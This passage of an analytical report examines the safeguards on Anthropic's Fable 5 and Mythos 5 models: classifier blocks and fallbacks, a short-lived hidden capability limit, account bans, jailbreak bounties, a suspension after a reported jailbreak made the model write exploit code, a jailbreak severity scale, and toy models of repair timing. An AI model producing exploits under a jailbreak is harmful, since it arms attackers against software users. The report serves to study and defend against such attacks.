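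Some users also encountered far more switches than the average suggests. Someone who used Fable 5 to edit letters might never have seen one, while a biologist could expect one almost every time. In October, Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. Approved organisations can apply for looser safeguards, but everyone else has to accept the weaker model or use another provider. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

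Anthropic has reduced the number of blocks several times since then. The August update to the biology classifier cut them by about 85%. It reached Anthropic's own apps and platform before the large cloud providers, so for a time the same biology question could have had different results depending on where the customer bought access. In September, Axios reported that Fable 5.1 had 85% fewer interventions on biology and medicine and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. The biology figure may be the August improvement reported again. In November, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology.

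If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned these two subjects, the share $c$ that concerned cybersecurity follows from

$$0.60c+0.40(1-c)=0.55,$$

which gives $c=0.75$. About three blocks in four would then have been for cybersecurity, though Anthropic's rounding makes this a rough estimate. The successive cuts also add up. If each applied to the same kind of use, cybersecurity blocks would have fallen to about 16% of their level under Fable 5, and biology blocks to about 9%.

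Le Goff's headline, *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, presents the figure as a drop in false positives, but Anthropic measured all blocks, including correct ones. Since most people have harmless aims, the total reveals almost nothing about attacks. Suppose 99 of every 100 blocked requests were harmless and one was dangerous. A new version that blocked only 45 of the same 100 requests would show a 55% drop whether or not it still blocked the dangerous one. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but the 55% is not evidence for or against that claim.

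A developer can reduce blocks by making a classifier better at telling requests apart or by narrowing what it covers. Anthropic says its August update did both: the company rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses, and the new classifier picks up subtler differences. Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the November models, reports that Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards are similar to Opus 5.5's. Some of the 60% drop may therefore come from a smaller safety margin rather than greater accuracy.

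### Benchmarks with and without the switch

We can estimate how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users by running the same tests on the model with and without them. Fable and Mythos come close to allowing this comparison, because they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The 0.7-percentage-point gap is small and could easily be chance. Anthropic reports cybersecurity and protein design results only for Mythos, although switching to a weaker model would affect those subjects most.

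Outside evidence is weaker. *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, from the German newsletter AInauten, reports that Fable 5 scored about ten points lower on one benchmark after its return in July than it had in June. Scores fell most on observability tasks, in which a model works out what software is doing from its logs and measurements, and less on tasks that connected different systems. The stricter classifier is a plausible cause, since Anthropic said the classifier flagged more harmless debugging. But the newsletter doesn't separate the tasks completed by Opus 4.8 from those completed by Fable 5, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the switch. For Fable 5.2, Le Goff mentions an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure caused a switch to Opus 4.8. That looks like a false positive, but one example isn't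 enough to estimate how often they occur.

Evaluators can easily end up testing a mixture of models by accident, as Yang did. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, now supports fallback. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model produced each reply, so an evaluator can score the two models separately. Anthropic says it is also starting to consider an account's trustworthiness when deciding what to block, so an evaluator's account may get different results from an ordinary customer's.

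To test the handover itself, an evaluator would need a set of tasks that reliably set off the classifiers. Let $s_W$ be the fallback model's score when it receives the tasks directly, and $s_H$ its score when it takes them over from the main model. If

$$s_H-s_W$$

is close to zero, the switch reduces the service to the weaker model's abilities, as Anthropic intends. A positive difference would mean that some of the stronger model's ability had crossed over, most likely through the text it had already written. A negative one would mean that the handover damages legitimate work. The evaluator should test blocks before and during a reply separately, because the fallback model receives different material in each case.

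An evaluator could make the same comparison for refusals by measuring how often the fallback model declines a harmful request that arrives directly and how often it declines the same request after a switch. Anthropic's launch figures do not include a success rate for attacks on the fallback model. More than 1,000 hours of work in a bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, and one outside partner's harmful single requests about cyberattacks all failed, but those tests measured how well the service keeps harmful requests away from Fable 5. The figures for sessions and blocks measure how often the service switches models.

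### Safeguards that users couldn't see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it treated requests about developing the most advanced language models differently. The service made Fable 5 less effective at these tasks without telling the user, rather than refusing or switching to a weaker model. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original description from Anthropic's technical report on the model, which said the company planned to use methods such as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or applying a small set of retrained weights.

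Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and to have little effect on anything except the restricted work. Together, these figures suggest a heavy burden for a few customers. If those organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who together sent 1% of all traffic, the share would have been about 3%.

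A reasonable argument for hiding a safeguard is that it gives an attacker even less feedback than the uniform refusals that McKenzie and colleagues recommended. With no sign that the safeguard had acted, the attacker would have to notice that the answers were worse than they should be, which is difficult without an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison.

Legitimate users also can't tell when a hidden limit has weakened an answer. An engineer who gets poor advice can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model is bad at it, or a classifier has made a mistake, so they don't know to report the false positive or try another model. A researcher comparing models would publish the wrong score. Plain refusals and visible switches avoid these problems, though they may have others.

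Commentary at the time also distinguished visible filters from hidden limits. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, found the visible filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. It called the hidden limits "the damaging part of the safety story". Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, described a backlash against the visible downgrades to Opus 4.8 and thought that showing the switch was more transparent but wouldn't satisfy everyone.

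According to thezvi, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. The list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, notes that an earlier version described the initial form of these safeguards. By October, Fable 5, 5.1 and Opus 5.5 visibly switched to another model for such requests, and API users received a refusal that named the subject.

With the November models, Anthropic added a limit during training. Help Net Security reports that the limit kept certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models, at roughly the level of Opus 5.5. The research group METR tested an early version before release and found it stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. A limit inside the model needs no classifier to trigger it and involves no handover. Anthropic also announced the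 limit, so customers know where to expect weaker results. But it applies to every user of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and an organisation with a good reason to need those skills can't regain them by passing a verification check.

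## Slow layers, and repair after a breach

Once a user has read a harmful answer, no later safeguard can take it back. The developer can still find out what happened, stop that user from getting the next answer, and repair the safeguard that failed. These slower layers protect people only if the attacker needs more time than the developer does. Finding someone misusing the model after a month may be soon enough if they need six months of help with a weapon, but too late if they need a single working exploit.

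### Log review and account bans

Some reviews run as soon as the model has replied, but others take longer. Anthropic searches for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks with offline classifiers that are more powerful than the ones screening live conversations. They can spend longer on each conversation because no user is waiting. Meanwhile, the attacker already has the answers and can keep asking. Anthropic's usual 30-day retention period also limits these reviews. If an attacker spreads their questions over three months, reviewers can see the whole pattern only if Anthropic keeps summaries or flagged records for longer.

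If a review finds misuse, the developer can ban the account. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Another 54 had used it to help them move through a network after breaking in, so some of these bans probably came after an attack was well under way.

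The 832 accounts include only banned ones with enough detail to analyse, and the counts don't measure how long each was active before the ban. Anthropic rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. It thinks AI is helping attackers become more dangerous, but reviewers may also have become better at spotting the dangerous ones.

High-risk attackers are hard to identify early. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques hardly separates them. Using AI in the later, more demanding stages of an attack often did distinguish the high-risk attackers, but reviewers who rely on that sign may not see it until the attacker is already inside someone's network.

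A ban also delays the attacker, and a developer can measure the delay. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might do so. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below some limit. In the paper's example, the developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities.

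Banning the red-teamers would interrupt the search for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves their accounts open and tells them when it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results. If an attacker needs 100 answers, loses the account after every ten, and takes two days to replace it, the nine replacements add 18 days. If a new account took five minutes to open, they would add 45 minutes.

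### Reports from outsiders

Developers also learn about jailbreaks from people who report them. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme for such reports on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive and reward reports of security flaws. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, called this a big change because the bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers can't find and fix weaknesses at scale unless they give outside researchers an effective way to report them.

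Nobody can say in advance how long this layer will take, since it depends on when someone looks and whether they report what they find. Until then, the finder and anyone they tell can use the jailbreak. People who plan to misuse it have good reason to keep it secret, so a bounty works best when honest researchers are likely to find the same weakness independently. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might pay. They assume a novice has less than $30,000.

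### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards. By Friday, the US government had learned of the Amazon report, in which Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one.

The government imposed export controls on both models that day. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the approved organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models.

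Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier to block the behaviour the report described. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, with the large cloud providers to follow. The public had had access to Fable 5 for three days before losing it for 19. Discussions with the government presumably took up some of that time, so retraining the classifier alone may have been quicker.

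In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. But Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, so the protection depends on what the remaining answers contain as well as how often they appear. Anthropic didn't publish the number of tests. To be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%, it would have needed about 300 attempts without a failure, or more if any had got through.

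Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the new classifier flagged. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that its writer triggered a classifier while using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, and the service switched him to Opus 4.8. This is only one case, but it shows how the safeguards can hinder people who study them.

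### What outsiders tested

Anthropic maintains that the Amazon technique entered only the safety margin and exposed no hacking ability unique to its strongest models. The government had still treated the report as grounds for immediate controls. Resilient Cyber describes the concern as one of national security, because attackers might get offensive tools from a jailbroken model.

The government may have had good reason to act before anyone knew how far the technique could go, since it could lift a suspension later but nobody could recall an attack tool once it had spread. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models came only after the order. If that comparison is right, attackers could still have used one of those models to repeat what the Amazon researchers had done, despite the suspension.

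The table shows who tested the main claims.

| Claim | Who tested it |
|---|---|
| Weaker models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report | Anthropic |
| The technique reached only the safety margin | Anthropic's own judgement, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
| The old and new safeguards are both very strong | The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Anthropic |
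| Fable 5 has no known universal jailbreak | Anthropic's red-teamers and outside partners; FAR.AI also found none |

Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement says only that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have reached that view without measuring how often the new classifier stopped this technique.

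FAR.AI's result for Fable 5, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is more independent. But FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, so its result doesn't confirm the 99% figure or settle how serious the Amazon technique was.

Outside commentators disagree about how serious the reported jailbreak was. Resilient Cyber largely accepts Anthropic's account and points to Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who discussed reviewing parts of the Amazon report. AI Frontiers calls the technique "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" and argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk subjects. In Anthropic's terms, a narrow harmful jailbreak is worse than a minor one that stays in the safety margin. Resilient Cyber also mentions that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, but calls that jailbreak "alleged" too.

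### Matching the response to the breach

In June, developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Four scores determine the level. Capability gain measures how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, and breadth measures how many kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain the jailbreak.

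If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which staff may raise but not lower. They might raise it because the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no repair is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a harmless database example copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

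The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, has since published its own draft with much the same four measures. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that each measure is scored from 0 to 3. Suppose an expert finds a jailbreak that lets a model exploit one flaw as well as it could without safeguards. The jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain but 0 for scope, because it works on nothing else. If finding it took enormous computing power and using it requires constant expert guidance, the other two scores are also 0, for a total of 3 out of 12.

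Suppose someone then publishes the technique with a program that a novice can run. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery both rise to 3, and the total becomes 9. The developer now has much less time to respond, even though the model hasn't changed. If free tools could later exploit the same flaw equally well, as happened with Log4Shell, Anthropic's draft would rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however many people were using it. The Forum also treats capability gain as the most important score and uses it to limit the effect of the other three.

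By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably also be rated CJS-0, because every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. Yet the technique led to the withdrawal of two models. A shared scale might have prevented the withdrawals, but only if the government had trusted the comparison with other models. That comparison can reduce any jailbreak's rating to zero, so it matters a great deal whether the developer or an independent party carries it out.

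Anthropic proposes to use the rating to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also plans to have a team monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. But the promise applies only after confirmation and sets no deadline for a complete repair.

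Resilient Cyber expects the scale to have the same weaknesses as CVSS, the system that security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score measures how bad a flaw could be but doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it. Partly for that reason, the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on these scores. None of Anthropic's four scores directly measures whether attackers are using a jailbreak either, although its description of the most severe class mentions this. The four scores also don't cover what the model can access, even though the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, because AI companies would otherwise be grading flaws in their own products.

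### Time to break, detect and repair

Developers will probably never finish repairing jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible attack. Clymer and colleagues try to measure how long an attacker needs to find an attack that works, which the proof doesn't cover.

They assume that a novice needs at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm. Let $a$ be the number of attempts in a year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ the probability that someone who works for time $t$ succeeds, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long people are willing to work. The expected yearly harm is then

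$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

To find how much risk the AI model adds, the developer subtracts the harm expected without it.

Safeguards reduce this risk by making people spend longer. If a novice makes $Q$ useful requests a day, and getting $r$ of them past the safeguards takes an extra time $E(r)$, then

$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

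For example, a novice who makes five requests a day needs 20 days to make 100. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 60 that they would otherwise have had on day 20. If 30 people a year would work for 20 days but only five would continue for 60, the safeguards stop 25 people a year from getting that far, even though none of them faced an impossible task.

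This works only while the safeguards hold. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes them useless. Risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. The developer has promised to fix any problem within a month of identifying it, if necessary by restricting access to the model. That leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily and call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

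A simpler calculation shows how the delays combine. Suppose a new jailbreak appears $B$ days after each repair, and the developer needs $W$ days to detect and fix it. New attempts begin at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, and each needs $L$ days of working access to the model. If people give up when the repair arrives, only those who start at least $L$ days before it can finish. The number who finish in a year is

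$$N=\frac{365}{B+W}\,\lambda\,(W-L),$$

provided that $W$ is greater than $L$. Otherwise nobody finishes.

The figures in the table are invented. One attempt begins every ten days, or about 36 a year. At first, detection takes 20 days and repair takes ten.

| Situation | Attempts that finish each year if the harm takes 14 days | Attempts that finish each year if the harm takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
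| Jailbreak after 60 days, 30 days to detect and repair | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| Jailbreak after 120 days, 30 days to detect and repair | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Jailbreak after 60 days, 15 days to detect and repair | 0.5 | 6.8 |

For the slower harm, halving the time to detect and repair a breach cuts finished attempts by over 90%, while doubling the time to break a layer cuts them by only 40%. For the one-day harm, both improvements help about equally. If one finished attempt in 20 caused a disaster, faster repair would reduce disasters from the slower harm from about one every three years to about one every 40 years.

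The estimate of 0.5 is probably too optimistic, because attackers can keep what they learn. An attacker who completes ten days of work before a repair may need only four more days when the next jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues' simulation accounts for this by letting people keep progress made before the safeguards failed. But both calculations assume that everyone can use a new jailbreak immediately, which exaggerates the danger if whoever finds it keeps it secret.

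Clymer and colleagues admit that their approach doesn't work well for harms that need few requests or little time, which may include some cyberattacks, and they leave these as an open problem. The 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable are well within their one-month deadline, but if the model had stayed available, someone who needed a single exploit could have finished much sooner. Withdrawing the model during the repair removed that opportunity but also cut off everyone else.

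### What can weaken during a repair

A repair is also a transition, and it can create new weaknesses. A classifier trained to stop one reported technique may learn features specific to that technique rather than what makes it harmful, and so miss a close variation. If the developer narrows a classifier to reduce false positives, as Anthropic did for biology in August, some harmful requests may get through because they resemble the newly permitted ones.

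An updated classifier can also miss fewer attacks overall while missing some that it used to catch. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 1,000 known attacks and the new one misses ten. If the old version caught all ten, the update has halved the miss rate but created ten new jailbreaks. To find them, the developer has to rerun the attacks that used to fail as well as those that used to succeed. Changes elsewhere in the system can weaken a safeguard too. Retraining a model, for example, may make its unchanged activation probe less accurate.

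Clymer and colleagues suggest a better test of a repair than repeating the original attack. The developer creates many variations of a known jailbreak, gives each to a different red-teamer, and measures how much the repair slows the red-teamers down. The developer doesn't train on their requests except to repair the jailbreaks it finds, because otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping only these testers.

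CAISI's tests of Fable 5 are the clearest reported case of outsiders examining safeguards before and after a change, but Anthropic published no success rates from them. Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that they can be tested independently. It didn't promise to wait for the results before deploying a repair.

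One reason not to wait for testing is that a known jailbreak keeps working in the meantime. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, which leaves little time for an outside test of each version. Suppose that in the earlier example, repairs take 15 days without outside testing and 20 days with it, but repairs made without it are worse, so the next jailbreak appears after 30 days instead of 60. Outside testing would then raise the number of completed attempts at the 14-day harm from 0.8 to 2.7 a year, but lower the number for the one-day harm from 11.4 to 8.7.

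A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by blocking too much at first and narrowing the block after testing. Anthropic roughly followed this pattern with its June classifier, saying it would reduce the extra false positives later. Until the developer narrows the block, users have some harmless requests refused, and each narrowing is another change that needs testing.
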